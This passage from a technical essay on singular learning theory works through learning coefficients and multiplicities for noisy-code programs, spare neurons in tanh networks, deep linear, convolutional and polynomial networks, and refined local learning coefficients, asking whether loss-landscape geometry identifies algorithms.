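| w₅ | B, reject | head stays | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| w₆ | B, reject | head moves left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

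To lowest order, the chance of a wrong answer on each input is the sum of the error probabilities, weighted by the numbers in that input's column. Squaring and averaging gives

H ≈ ⅙ [3w₁² + (w₂ + w₄)² + (w₃ + w₄ + 2w₅ + w₆)² + 4w₄²].

The four squares are independent, so the Hessian has rank 4. Besides the 24 flat directions, H is flat to second order along two combinations, one that raises w₅ and lowers w₃ by twice as much, and one that raises w₆ and lowers w₃ by the same amount. Murfet and Troiani interpret these combinations as a non-obvious trade-off between two lines of the program. But all the error probabilities start at zero, so lowering w₃ would make it negative and, as they point out, both directions lead out of the space of noisy codes.

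The curved directions fit how the program works. Half of the inputs start with A. On these inputs, the program is already in "accept" after one step, and the line for (A, accept) decides the final answer. The weight w₁ has a square of its own. Murfet and Troiani cite this match as a direct link between geometry and structure, but warn against reading too much into the exact curvatures, because K may not share them.

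The zero for the new state in the line for (A, reject) is more surprising, because that line is where the program detects an A. Misreading this new state once does no harm on the input A, because the universal machine draws a separate copy of it for each comparison in the second step. If the copy it compares with the line for (A, accept) is wrong, no line matches, and the machine keeps the current state. It draws another copy for this, which is normally "accept". So part of the flatness around detectA⁽⁰⁾ comes from the design of the universal machine rather than the program.

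### Separate branches

Suppose a program first sorts its inputs into two kinds, then handles each kind with its own lines of the table. An error in one branch cannot affect inputs handled by the other. So if entry i belongs to one branch and entry j to the other, then for every x at least one of gᵢ(x) and gⱼ(x) is zero, and the Hessian entry 2E[gᵢgⱼ] is zero. If we list the table entries branch by branch, the Hessian has a block of zeros between the two branches. The Hessian can still have nonzero entries between the table entries that sort the inputs and those in either branch.

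The formula for detectA⁽⁰⁾ gives a small example. The error w₁ matters only for inputs that start with A, the other five errors matter only for inputs that start with B, and no square in the formula contains both w₁ and another coordinate.

Influence functions are counts, so they can't be negative and their terms can't cancel in the average. A zero in the Hessian therefore means that no input in the data is sensitive to each of the two errors on its own. This makes the pattern of zeros good evidence about the program, but only while each coordinate keeps its meaning. A suitable linear change of coordinates makes any Hessian diagonal, whether or not the program has branches. To find branches this way, researchers need to know which parameters belong together, and in a neural network that is often what they are trying to find out.

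### Error correction

Some programs can recover from mistakes, for example by computing a result three times and taking a majority vote. If a program corrects every pattern of up to C errors, then P has no terms of order C or lower, and H is at most a constant times |w|^(2(C+1)). All points within a distance of about ε^(1/(2(C+1))) then have H below ε, up to a constant. In d dimensions the volume of that ball is proportional to ε^(d/(2(C+1))), so

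λ ≤ d/(2(C + 1)).

The April 2025 introduction presents error correction as leading to upper bounds on the learning coefficient of the loss L, with no limit on which errors can occur. The September 2026 revision states the bound only for a chosen set J of allowed errors, as λ_J ≤ d_J/(2(C + 1)), where d_J is the number of allowed errors and λ_J is the learning coefficient when all other error probabilities stay at zero. The restriction is necessary because the program's answer is its final state. If the universal machine misreads the new state in the last step, the answer changes and no steps remain to correct it. So when all errors are allowed, C is 0 and the formula gives only d/2, the value for a regular model.

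For detectA⁽⁰⁾, Murfet and Troiani take J to be the 24 individually harmless errors. Then C = 1 and λ_J ≤ 24/4 = 6. Pairs of these errors can still be harmful. On the input A, the universal machine might misread the line for (A, reject) as "write B", and then misread the new state in the line for (B, accept) as "reject". If these are the only two possible errors, with probabilities a and b, then H = a²b²/2, which gives the same cross as the two-layer network.

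The bound of 6 is far from tight. Only two of the 24 errors change the state the machine moves to, one in the line for (blank, accept) and one in the line for (B, accept). If neither occurs, the program always answers correctly, whatever happens to the other 22 entries. H is therefore small whenever these two probabilities are small, and λ_J is at most 1. The general bound depends on how many errors a program can survive, but not on which entries the damaging combinations share, and here the shared entries matter more.

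It is also unclear whether error correction lowers λ overall, because the correcting instructions can themselves go wrong, which gives the program new ways to fail. Murfet and Troiani say that majority voting seems to lower λ if the voting is free of errors, but they leave open whether it can still do so when the voting has errors. The answer would affect which kinds of program a Bayesian learner favours.

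### Do two programs for one function really differ?

*Programs as Singularities* states in its abstract that two algorithms with the same predictions can correspond to singularities with different geometries, but it doesn't work out a pair with different values of λ. It compares detectA⁽⁰⁾ and detectA⁽¹⁾ only in the direction of the error w₃, where the universal machine misses an A. In both programs, this error has one harmful path, on the input BA, and the second derivative of H is 1/3, so the two programs have the same geometry in that direction.

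With six inputs and two steps, we can finish the comparison by hand. Error probabilities are never negative, so the contributions of different error patterns can't cancel. Near a correct program, P is comparable to a sum with one term for each smallest pattern of errors that flips an answer. Each term is the product of the probabilities of the errors in its pattern. For H to be below ε, each term has to be below about √ε. So λ and m depend only on the list of smallest patterns.

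In detectA⁽⁰⁾, six errors can flip an answer on their own. The probability of each has to be below about √ε, which multiplies the volume by √ε, so the six contribute 6 × ½ = 3 to λ. All the other damaging patterns involve a wrong new state in the line for (blank, accept) or (B, accept). Keeping those two probabilities below √ε as well suppresses these patterns and adds 2 × ½ = 1. No other way of suppressing them leaves as much volume, so λ = 4 and m = 1.

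In detectA⁽¹⁾, there are again six errors that can each flip an answer on their own. The list is the same, except that the line for (blank, accept) replaces the line for (A, accept), because this program steps left onto a blank after it finds an A. In the other damaging patterns, the head has to stay or move right when it should move left, and then the line for (A, accept) or (B, accept) has to give "reject". We can suppress these patterns by keeping either the two wrong moves or the two wrong states rare. Either way adds 1 to λ, so λ = 4 again. But now there are two equally good ways, which meet at the program itself like the two lines of the cross, so m = 2.

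A third program, which does have a different λ, is detectA⁽⁰⁾ with the new state reversed in the lines for (B, reject), (B, accept) and (blank, accept). When it reads a B, it accepts provisionally, moves right, and switches to reject unless the next symbol is an A. After two steps it gives the same answers as the other two programs on every string of As and Bs. Eight errors can now each flip an answer alone, which contributes 4 to λ. In the line for (A, reject), writing a blank, moving left and failing to accept are each harmless if they happen once, but any two such errors flip an answer. The probability of each of these three errors therefore has to be below about ε^(1/4), which adds 3 × ¼ to λ.

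| Program | Errors that can flip an answer alone | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| detectA⁽⁰⁾ | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| detectA⁽¹⁾ | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Provisional acceptance | 8 | 4¾ | 1 |

So the abstract's claim is correct even for tiny programs. After n examples, the neighbourhood of detectA⁽⁰⁾ has gained posterior weight over that of the third program by a factor proportional to n^(3/4), which is about 32,000 when n is a million. Between detectA⁽⁰⁾ and detectA⁽¹⁾, the factor is only log n, in favour of the program that random search found. These numbers depend on the time limit. With a limit of three steps, the third program would wrongly accept BB.

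The first two programs also show that λ alone can't identify an algorithm. Both have λ = 4, but one stays on the A it has found, while the other erases the A and steps away.

### What the geometry depends on

Murfet and Troiani acknowledge that their construction involves many choices. They consider a universal machine that recognises a certain part of a program and looks up its result in a built-in table instead of computing it. Errors in that part then have no effect, so the geometry doesn't reflect any structure there. Less extreme changes to the universal machine, or to its encoding in linear logic, can also change the geometry. Murfet and Troiani speculate that some features might persist through such changes, just as the length of the shortest program for a string changes by at most a constant when the universal machine changes, but there is currently no theory of which features would.

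They conclude that a program's internal structure belongs to the whole process of running its table on a particular machine, not to the table alone. This makes it easier to defend the claim that geometry supervenes on structure. The claim is false across universal machines if structure means only the table, because one table has different germs on different machines. Including the way the universal machine runs the table removes this counterexample, since changing the machine then changes the structure along with the geometry. But it also makes the claim trivial, as it is for a network when structure means the complete list of parameters.

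Structure does not supervene on geometry if structure means the whole table. Suppose we edit detectA⁽⁰⁾ so that its head moves left in the line for (A, accept). In a two-step run, this line can be used only in the last step, when the move no longer matters, even if other errors occur. H therefore does not depend on that entry, and the edited program has the same germ. As with the network whose second input was always zero, a defender of supervenience can exclude from structure any differences that never affect an answer, although the two programs could behave differently in longer runs.

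These examples rule out identifying germs with complete programs, but germs could still be identified with whatever part of a program's structure affects its answers when it makes mistakes. Murfet and Troiani's formulas come close to this for H, but partly because they already describe structure in terms of error patterns. The examples of branches, error correction and detectA are the evidence that error patterns capture what a programmer would recognise as structure.

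The most important limitation for neural networks is that the relation between geometry and structure depends on how the space between programs is filled in. Murfet and Troiani say that most ways of filling it in would produce no deep relation. Unused parts of a program would often still show up as flat directions, but a small move in parameter space would not generally correspond to a meaningful change in how the program runs. They regard their main contribution as building a space where small moves do correspond to such changes. Nobody designed the weights of a neural network to have this property, but changing a weight does alter one connection in the computation, which is why they think the idea may carry over.

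### Learning coefficients and program length

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) connects program length, the usual measure of a program's simplicity, to λ. The Solomonoff distribution M assigns a string z a probability equal to the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs whose output begins with z. A string is likely if many short programs produce it, and −log M(z) serves as its code length.

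Some of these programs are samplers, which read part of their input as random bits. For any Bayesian model that satisfies certain computability conditions, Troiani and Murfet build a sampler that approximates it. The sampler begins with the whole parameter space, divided into cells. Before it writes the t-th data point, it picks smaller and smaller cells inside the current one, at random according to the prior, until moving within a cell changes the log-probability of a data point by at most 1/t². It then draws the data point from the model at the centre of the cell. The errors in log-probability add up to at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. So the sampler's probability for any dataset, however large, is within a factor of e^(π²/6), or about 5.2, of the Bayesian model's.

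This sampler is one of the programs in the sum that defines M. When Watanabe's free energy formula applies, it follows that

−log M(data) ≤ nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

where w₀ is an optimal parameter. The O(1) term includes the length of the model's description, which does not grow with n.

This helps with the contrived one-parameter model of Lau and colleagues, in which a random lookup table had a smaller λ than the identity function. The smaller λ makes the log n term small, but the table's description has to contain every random entry, which makes the constant term large. For moderate amounts of data, the constant term can be larger than the log n term.

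The inequality goes only one way, since another program might describe the same data more briefly. Its λ is also a property of a whole model and a data source, not of any one algorithm within the model. Troiani and Murfet's theorem therefore strengthens the case for λ as a measure of simplicity, but it does not show that two algorithms inside the same model have different geometry. The evidence for that comes from the calculations with noisy codes.

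## Theorems about neural networks: smaller networks inside larger ones

The theorems about ordinary neural networks concern a simpler structure than a program's instructions. A network often has more neurons than it needs, so a smaller network of the same type could compute the same function. Mathematicians have worked out how the extra neurons shape the set of optimal parameters, and have calculated λ exactly for some architectures.

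### Parameters and functions

Parameter space contains every setting of the weights, and the loss landscape, its germs and λ are all defined on it. The neuromanifold is a different space, the set of functions that an architecture can express. It has its own singular points, which are easy to confuse with the singularities of the loss in parameter space.

A map takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with those weights. The settings that give the same function form that function's fibre. If the network can represent the target exactly, the optimal parameters are the target's fibre.

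For example, a linear network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and two outputs can express exactly the 2 × 2 matrices of rank at most one, which form a cone. The cone's singular point is its tip, the zero matrix, which the network could compute even without its hidden neuron. Kohn, in *Neuromanifolds*, gives two sources of such singular points. One is a loss of rank in the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives, of the map from weights to functions, so small changes to the weights can change the function in fewer independent ways than usual. The other is an unusual fibre, for instance when two distant settings of the weights give the same function.

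A singular point in parameter space need not have a counterpart in function space. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, considers a single neuron that computes b·(ax)². Its functions are the multiples of x², which form a straight line with no singular points. But if the target is zero, K is proportional to a⁴b² and λ = 1/4, while every other target has λ = 1/2. Some examples below show the reverse. Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2026), in *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, call the two notions of singularity "different and incomparable".

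### One spare neuron

Suppose a network with two hidden neurons computes a₁tanh(b₁x) + a₂tanh(b₂x), and the target is tanh(x), which needs only one neuron. If the first neuron does the work, the second can be harmless in three ways:

- Its outgoing weight a₂ is zero, and b₂ can take any value.
- Its incoming weight b₂ is zero, and a₂ can take any value.
- It duplicates the first neuron, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the outgoing weights can take any values that add up to 1.

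In the first two cases the neuron is dead. Each case gives a line of optimal parameters. The two dead lines meet where a₂ and b₂ are both zero, and the duplicate line meets the first dead line where a₂ = 0 and b₂ = 1. We can therefore change which neuron computes the function without ever raising the loss, by setting a₂ to zero, moving b₂ to 1, and then shifting the outgoing weight from the first neuron to the second until the first is dead.

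Shun-ichi Amari, Kenji Fukumizu and Watanabe studied arrangements like these long before the recent interest in algorithms. Fukumizu and Amari showed in 2000 that a critical point of a smaller network, where the gradient of the loss is zero, can become a line of critical points in a larger one. A tanh network is reducible if a smaller one can compute the same function. Matthew Farrugia-Roberts proved in 2023 that the parameters computing the same function as a reducible network with one hidden layer form a connected set, in which a path of straight segments joins any two points.

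We can compute λ for the two-neuron example by expanding the network's output near each line. Each expression in the table is comparable to K. The variables s and t are the two combinations of weights that change the output in the ways the needed neuron can, and u = b₂ − 1.

| Spare neuron | K near this point | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead, a₂ = 0 and b₂ not 0, 1 or −1 | s² + t² + a₂² | 3/2 | 1 |
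| Dead, b₂ = 0 and a₂ not 0 | s² + t² + b₂² | 3/2 | 1 |
| Dead, both weights zero | s² + t² + a₂²b₂² | 3/2 | 2 |
| Duplicate, both outgoing weights nonzero | s² + t² + u⁴ | 5/4 | 1 |
| Duplicate, a₂ = 0 | s² + t² + a₂²u⁴ | 5/4 | 1 |

The fourth power appears because two duplicates can move apart while their weighted average stays the same. The first-order changes in the output then cancel, and the loss squares the second-order change that remains.

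A one-neuron network would have λ = 1, and a target that needs both neurons has λ = 2. A dead neuron therefore adds 1/2 to λ, and a duplicate adds 1/4. The dead and duplicate settings all compute the same function, but with n = 1,000,000 examples, the posterior puts about n^(1/4), or 32, times as much probability near the duplicates as near a typical dead neuron, ignoring constants.

### Many spare neurons

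Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives upper bounds on λ for networks with one hidden layer and any number of spare neurons. He compares the formula to shopping. With one input and one output, each spare neuron supplies one coin. The coins buy independent ways to change the network's output, and the price of each is the power of the small incoming weights at which that change first appears.

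The bound on λ is the number of needed neurons plus half of a count k. To find k, we start with the number of spare neurons and subtract the terms of an increasing sequence, in order, until the next term is larger than what remains. Then k is the number of terms subtracted, plus the remainder divided by the next term. For dead tanh neurons, the sequence is 1, 3, 5 and so on, because the Taylor series of tanh has only odd powers. For spare neurons that all duplicate one needed neuron, the sequence is 2, 3, 4 and so on, because the needed neuron can already make the first-order change.

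| Spare neurons | Amount added to λ if all are dead (at most) | Amount added if all are duplicates (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.6 |

Duplicates therefore give the smaller bound when there are few spare neurons, and dead neurons give it when there are ten or more. For the swish activation, a smooth relative of ReLU, the switch comes after 17 spare neurons. For tanh with one input, Kurumadani found that the smaller bound equals the exact λ that Miki Aoyagi had derived earlier. Ten spare neurons have 20 weights, which would add 10 to λ in a regular model but add only about 1.57 here.

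The bound depends on the activation function and on the numbers of inputs, outputs, needed neurons and spare neurons. It does not depend on the needed neurons' weights, as long as their contributions to the output are linearly independent. So two targets that need the same number of neurons have the same bound, even if they are different functions.

A ReLU neuron can also be dead because its input is negative on every data point. Whether this happens depends on the data as well as on the neuron's weights. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, removes such neurons before calculating λ because small changes to their weights have no effect. They add nothing to λ, whereas a dead tanh neuron adds 1/2.

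### Rank in deep linear networks

Kurumadani's bound is sometimes too high. For a network with identity activation, a target of zero, and input, hidden and output layers that all have the same even width d, the bound is d²/2, but earlier work by Aoyagi and Watanabe gives the exact value of λ as 3d²/8. Aoyagi has since found λ for linear networks of any depth.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, simplified her complicated formula for λ to half the codimension of the set of optimal parameters. The codimension is the number of independent conditions a parameter setting must meet to belong to the largest part of that set. For other models, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ, which is why they describe deep linear networks as "mildly singular".

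For example, suppose the product of the two 2 × 2 matrices in a two-layer network has to be zero. Setting either matrix to zero imposes four conditions. Only three are needed if each matrix has rank one and the first sends every input in a direction that the second maps to zero. One condition lowers the rank of the second matrix, and two align the columns of the first with that direction. So λ = 3/2. In these solutions, which are the most plentiful, each layer discards part of the information.

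The next table gives the results of the exact formula for networks without biases whose layers all have width 3. The rank is the number of independent directions in the target map's output.

| Rank of target | λ, one layer | λ, two layers | λ, three or more layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

A single layer is a regular model with nine parameters, so λ is 4.5 whatever the target. With more layers, targets of low rank have a lower λ, so a Bayesian learner is biased towards them. For width d and target rank r, the formula reduces to

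λ = r(2d − r)/2 + (d − r)(d − r + 1)/4

once there are at least d − r layers. Aoyagi emphasises that λ decreases with depth, and offers this as one reason why deep linear networks are effective, but in these networks the decrease stops at that point. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, found that λ can also fall with depth in small polynomial networks that reuse the same weights. They used an algorithm that calculates λ exactly for any polynomial in two variables.

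λ doesn't always reveal the rank. In the two-layer network, ranks 2 and 3 both have λ = 4.5 and differ only in multiplicity, which is 2 for rank 2 and 1 for rank 3. It also says little about where a bottleneck is. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi proved that when the target is zero, the codimension doesn't depend on the order of the layer widths. So a network with widths 5, 2, 5 and one with widths 5, 5, 2 both have λ = 4.5, although the first has 20 weights and the second has 35.

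### Fully connected and convolutional networks

These calculations concern parameter space. Shahverdi and colleagues asked whether smaller networks also produce singular points in the neuromanifold. They studied networks whose activations are typical polynomials of high degree, because algebraic geometry then applies to the functions as well as the parameters.

For multilayer perceptrons, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, a theorem shows that functions computed by a network with dead neurons are often singular points of the neuromanifold. The theorem requires an activation with enough nonzero terms and a condition on the layer widths. It doesn't show that every singular point arises this way.

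Shahverdi and colleagues also proved that dead neurons can stall training. Suppose all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are zero, and its activation function is zero at zero. Changing only the incoming weights has no effect because the outgoing weights are zero, and changing only the outgoing weights has no effect because the neuron outputs zero. The gradient for all of these weights is therefore zero on any dataset, so if the rest of the network is at a critical point of the squared loss, the whole network is too. They showed that such critical points occur with positive probability over datasets. This may help to explain why trained networks often discard neurons, although the theorem doesn't distinguish minima from saddle points, which gradient descent can leave.

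Convolutional networks, which slide a short list of weights called a filter along the input, behave differently. In a network with two layers that each have a filter of length two, the filters (a, 0) and (0, b) compute the same function as (0, a) and (b, 0), because the first pair shifts the input in the second layer and the other pair shifts it in the first. A smaller network with filters of length one could compute the same function, apart from the shift. The neuromanifold crosses itself at this function because two separate parts of parameter space produce it.

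For networks of this kind with one channel (one filter per layer), Shahverdi and colleagues proved that, apart from the zero function, the singular points are exactly the functions of smaller networks whose shifts cancel in this way. But at each setting of the weights, every small change alters the function to first order. So with the squared loss and sufficiently varied data, K is shaped like a bowl and λ is half the number of weights. The two filters together have four weights, so λ = 2 whether or not shorter filters would do. The two-neuron tanh network also has four weights, but its λ drops from 2 to 3/2 or 5/4 when one neuron is enough.

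These smaller convolutional networks also don't attract critical points the way dead neurons do. A smaller network inside a larger one therefore corresponds to flat directions in a multilayer perceptron but not in these convolutional networks, so a low λ in a perceptron with spare neurons doesn't imply the same for other architectures. Practical convolutional networks usually have many channels, and a channel can be dead or duplicated much as a neuron can, so they may well show both kinds of behaviour.

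### When every neuron is needed

Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, proved a more complete result about the parameter space of multilayer perceptrons whose activation is a single power, z^r. If r is large enough, the Jacobian loses rank exactly where some neuron is dead or has incoming weights proportional to those of another neuron in the same layer. But the theorem requires r above 36 even for a network with two hidden layers of two neurons and two outputs, and above 72,900 if the hidden layers and the output layer each have ten neurons. Kohn and colleagues also warn that such a simple equivalence might not hold for ReLU.

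Kohn conjectured in her slides that the singular points of neuromanifolds correspond to smaller networks too. Graziani (2026), in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, found a counterexample for networks with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, two outputs and the activation z². It is the function that takes (x, y) to the pair ((x² + y²)², (x² − y²)²).

One network computes x² and y² in its first hidden layer. It takes their sum and difference, squares them in the second layer, and outputs the results. Another network computes (x + y)² and (x − y)² first, and from these obtains x² + y² and 2xy. It squares both, and then gets its second output by subtraction, using the identity

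(x² − y²)² = (x² + y²)² − (2xy)².

No neuron in either network is dead or duplicated, and no rescaling or reordering of neurons turns one network into the other. A third solution requires complex weights. The neuromanifold crosses itself at this function. Graziani relates the example to a version of Fermat's last theorem for polynomials, which rules out similar coincidences for cubes and higher powers. Graziani also conjectures that such singular points disappear when the activation degrees are high enough.

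In the later note, Graziani calculated λ for this function. The network has twelve weights, and four of the directions in which they can move only rescale neurons. λ is half the number of remaining directions, or 4, and m = 1. A typical function of this architecture has the same values, so the crossing does not affect them. This is because λ depends on the neighbourhood of one parameter setting at a time, while the crossing comes from two distant neighbourhoods that produce the same function.

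The two networks share more than λ. Near either one, K becomes a sum of eight squares after a smooth change of coordinates, so their germs are equivalent under that rule. If computing x² − y² directly is a different mechanism from computing 2xy and subtracting, then networks with the same geometry in this sense can differ in structure. A defender could reply that the second network is essentially the first with its input rotated by 45 degrees and a different last layer. The difference would then be a detail, as one might say the choice of frequencies is in the clock algorithm for modular addition.

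### Does this structure amount to an algorithm?

Rank and the number of neurons needed describe how large a computation has to be, but not which computation it is. For example, one 3 × 3 matrix replaces each of three inputs with their average, and another keeps the first input and sets the other two to zero. Both have rank one, so a two-layer linear network has λ = 4 for either target. Here λ measures how complex the target is for that architecture, but a researcher can't use it to determine which of the two functions the network computes.

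The spare tanh neuron comes closer to a difference in mechanism, because the dead and duplicate arrangements compute the same function with different λ. But removing the dead neuron or merging the duplicates gives the same one-neuron network. Most programmers would probably say that a program with an unused line and one that splits a sum into two identical terms use the same algorithm. If so, the example refutes the claim that geometry supervenes on structure. To keep the claim, we would have to count the arrangement of spare parts as structure, and λ would then depend on how the network stores its algorithm as well as on the algorithm itself.

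## Exact calculation: how much structure one number can carry

With dead and duplicate neurons, λ differs although the algorithm is arguably the same. Losses with very different geometry can also have the same λ, even with only two parameters.

### Three losses with the same coefficient

Consider three models with parameters x and y between −1 and 1. The inputs u₁ and u₂ vary independently around zero with the same spread, and the right answer is always zero. The first model predicts x·u₁ and never uses y, the second predicts x²·u₁ + y²·u₂, and the third predicts x·y·u₁. Up to constant factors, their excess losses are x², x⁴ + y⁴ and x²y², respectively.

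For x², the points with K ≤ ε form a strip of width 2√ε and height 2, so the area is 4√ε. For x⁴ + y⁴, we substitute x = ε^(1/4)·s and y = ε^(1/4)·t, which turns the condition into s⁴ + t⁴ ≤ 1. This region is a rounded square with an area of about 3.71. Areas in x and y are √ε times those in s and t, so the original area is about 3.71√ε. The loss x²y² is the one from the two-layer network, and its zeros form a cross. For the last column of the table, we treat the three losses as equally large regions of one model and ignore sampling noise.

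| K | Optimal set | Area where K ≤ ε | λ | m | Posterior weight after a million examples, relative to x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | a line | 4√ε | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | a point | 3.71√ε | 1/2 | 1 | 0.93 |
| x²y² | two crossing lines | 4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 7.9 |

λ is 1/2 for all three. The multiplicity m separates the crossing from the others, but the line and the point share both numbers.

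So λ can't identify a singularity. If each singularity belonged to its own algorithm, as the identity reading requires, λ couldn't identify an algorithm either. On weaker readings, several singularities could belong to one algorithm, so we need examples of different algorithms with the same λ. The three models are such examples if we count using one weight, squaring two weights and multiplying two weights as different computations. The programs detectA⁽⁰⁾ and detectA⁽¹⁾ are another example, since both have λ = 4.

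The algorithm of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues shows why such different losses have the same λ. It plots each term xᵃyᵇ of a polynomial at the point (a, b), adds everything above and to the right of these points, and fills in any dents to form the Newton polygon. If the polygon's boundary crosses the diagonal at (δ, δ), then λ = 1/δ. The boundary is a vertical line for x², a sloping segment from (4, 0) to (0, 4) for x⁴ + y⁴, and a corner for x²y². All three boundaries cross the diagonal at (2, 2), so λ = 1/2 for each loss.

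The polygon gives the correct λ only in suitable coordinates. For (x + y)², it crosses the diagonal at (1, 1), which gives the wrong value, λ = 1. Replacing y with y − x turns the loss into y² and gives the correct value, 1/2. The algorithm makes such substitutions until the polygon gives the correct λ, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues proved an upper bound on how many it needs.

Collisions also come in continuous families. Kosta and Windisch (2024), in *Classification of real hyperplane singularities by real log canonical thresholds*, derived a formula for products of linear factors. For each place where some factors vanish together, we divide the number of conditions that define the place by the total power of those factors. λ is the smallest of these ratios. Take

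K = x²y²(x − y)²(x − ty)²

which is zero on four lines through the origin. Each line gives 1/2, and the origin gives 2/8, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1 for every t except 0 and 1. Yet a smooth change of coordinates can't generally turn one of these losses into another. It can put three of the lines wherever we like, but the slope of the fourth is then fixed. Since λ is rational and m is a whole number, there are only countably many pairs of values, too few to label a continuum of germs.

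### What a difference in λ proves

Collisions matter less for predicting what a Bayesian learner will do. The point has 0.93 times the posterior weight of the line for any number of examples, so the learner barely favors the line, and it is correct that both have the same λ. The crossing's weight relative to the line grows only in proportion to log n, whereas a difference in λ would make it change as a power of n.

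Smooth coordinate changes leave λ unchanged. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that the same is true of any coordinate change that stretches or shrinks distances by at most a constant factor, even if it has corners. One such change turns each direction around the origin by a different angle, which can move the four lines to new slopes, so λ is the same for all the slopes.

Different values of λ therefore prove that the geometry differs, but equal values prove very little, just as two blood samples of the same type can come from different people.

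However, the proof requires exact values, and researchers usually have only estimates. Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that their estimates for transformers are accurate, but they have reason to believe that a component with a higher estimate has a higher coefficient.

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues compared estimates of λ with exact values in small polynomial networks that reuse the same weights. The estimates were between 10% and 75% too low, and in one case they ranked two networks in the wrong order. The exact λ is 0.188 for a two-layer network with activation z³ and 0.150 for one with activation z⁴, but the estimates were 0.081 and 0.093. The researchers used the same sampler settings throughout, and comparisons within one transformer may be more reliable.

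### Two explanations for the same test answers

Item response theory models statistically how people answer test questions. *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani, 2026) calculates λ for a standard model in which the chance of a right answer depends on a(θ − b), where θ is the respondent's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how strongly the answers depend on ability.

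Suppose that all respondents are equally able and that they answer some question correctly exactly half the time. One explanation is that a = 0, so the question doesn't measure ability. Another is that b = θ, so the question's difficulty matches everyone's ability. The two explanations predict different results for a more able respondent. If another question fixes the respondents' abilities as equal, this question adds a term comparable to a²(b − θ)² to the loss. The optimal parameters again form a cross, with one explanation on each line.

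One example is a test with ten questions and five respondents, in which the success rate is one half for nine questions and something else for the tenth. The formula of Suzuki and colleagues gives λ = 7 at every optimal point, whichever explanation holds for each of the nine questions. The multiplicity is one more than the number of questions for which both explanations hold at once, so it ranges from 1 to 10. The number of directions in which the loss curves ranges from 14 down to 5. Each question for which both explanations hold removes one curved direction, which lowers λ by 1/2, but the product term adds 1/2 back, so λ stays the same while the geometry and the explanation of the answers change.

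These results assume that the same people answer the same test many times, whereas real studies usually collect more data by adding people.

### Crossings that no local measurement can detect

A one-parameter model can illustrate why λ had its usual value at the crossing that Graziani found. Suppose the model outputs the point (t² − 1, t³ − t) in the plane, and the target is the origin. As t varies, the output traces a curve that crosses itself at the origin, because t = 1 and t = −1 both give that point. Let K be the squared distance from the target. Near t = 1, both outputs change at a rate of 2, so K is about 8(t − 1)² and λ = 1/2. The value of λ is the same if the target is any other point on the curve.

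The curve (t², t³) has a cusp at the origin, where K = t⁴ + t⁶ and λ = 1/4. Elsewhere on the curve, λ is 1/2.

Graziani proved that polynomial networks without dead or duplicated neurons follow the same pattern. Let d be the number of weights minus the number of directions that only rescale neurons. If small weight changes can alter the function in d independent ways at every parameter setting that produces the target, then λ = d/2 and m = 1, the same values as for a typical function, even if the set of functions crosses itself at the target. If some setting allows only r < d independent changes, then λ is at most (d + r)/4. The cusp has d = 1 and r = 0, so the bound is 1/4.

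Graziani's proof shows that measurements much finer than λ also fail to detect crossings. At each parameter setting over such a crossing, the map from weights to functions looks like a linear projection in suitable coordinates, just as it does at an ordinary point. So no coordinate-independent property of the germ at one setting can reveal the crossing.

### One coefficient per component and per dataset

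Wang and colleagues' refined coefficients offer a partial remedy, which is to replace the single number with many. They divide the trained weights into a component v*, such as one attention head, and the remaining weights u*. They also choose a data distribution q′, which may differ from the training distribution, and write L′ for the loss on it. Then

vol(t) = volume of the v near v* with |L′(u*, v) − L′(u*, v*)| < t

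λ(v, q′) = limit of log₂[vol(t) / vol(t/2)] as t goes to zero.

The weight-refined LLC uses the training distribution and lets only one component vary, with all other weights frozen at their trained values. The data-refined LLC lets all the weights vary but uses the loss on different data. It is computed for the same architecture and trained parameters, without retraining. Researchers can also combine the two by varying one component and using the loss on chosen data.

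Refined coefficients separate the three losses that λ could not:

| K | All parameters move | Only x moves | Only y moves | Data with u₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x²y² | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

All values are for the solution x = y = 0. A zero means the loss is exactly flat, so the volume doesn't shrink. Refinement also separates the two explanations of the test answers. If only a moves, the coefficient is 0 when b = θ and 1/2 when a = 0 is the only explanation that holds. When all but two weights are frozen and the loss is comparable to a polynomial, the algorithm of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues can calculate weight-refined coefficients exactly.

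The data-refined definition requires v* to minimise L′ among nearby values of v. A model trained on a mixture of text usually fails this condition for code, because training on code alone would lower its loss on code. If we apply the formula anyway, the parameters with nearly unchanged loss form a slab whose thickness is proportional to t, so the coefficient is 1 for every such network. The condition holds when the model's predictions are exactly right on all the training data and q′ covers part of that data. In other cases, estimates made at a fixed scale may still be useful, but there is no informative exact coefficient for them to approximate.

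### Does a table of coefficients escape the objection?

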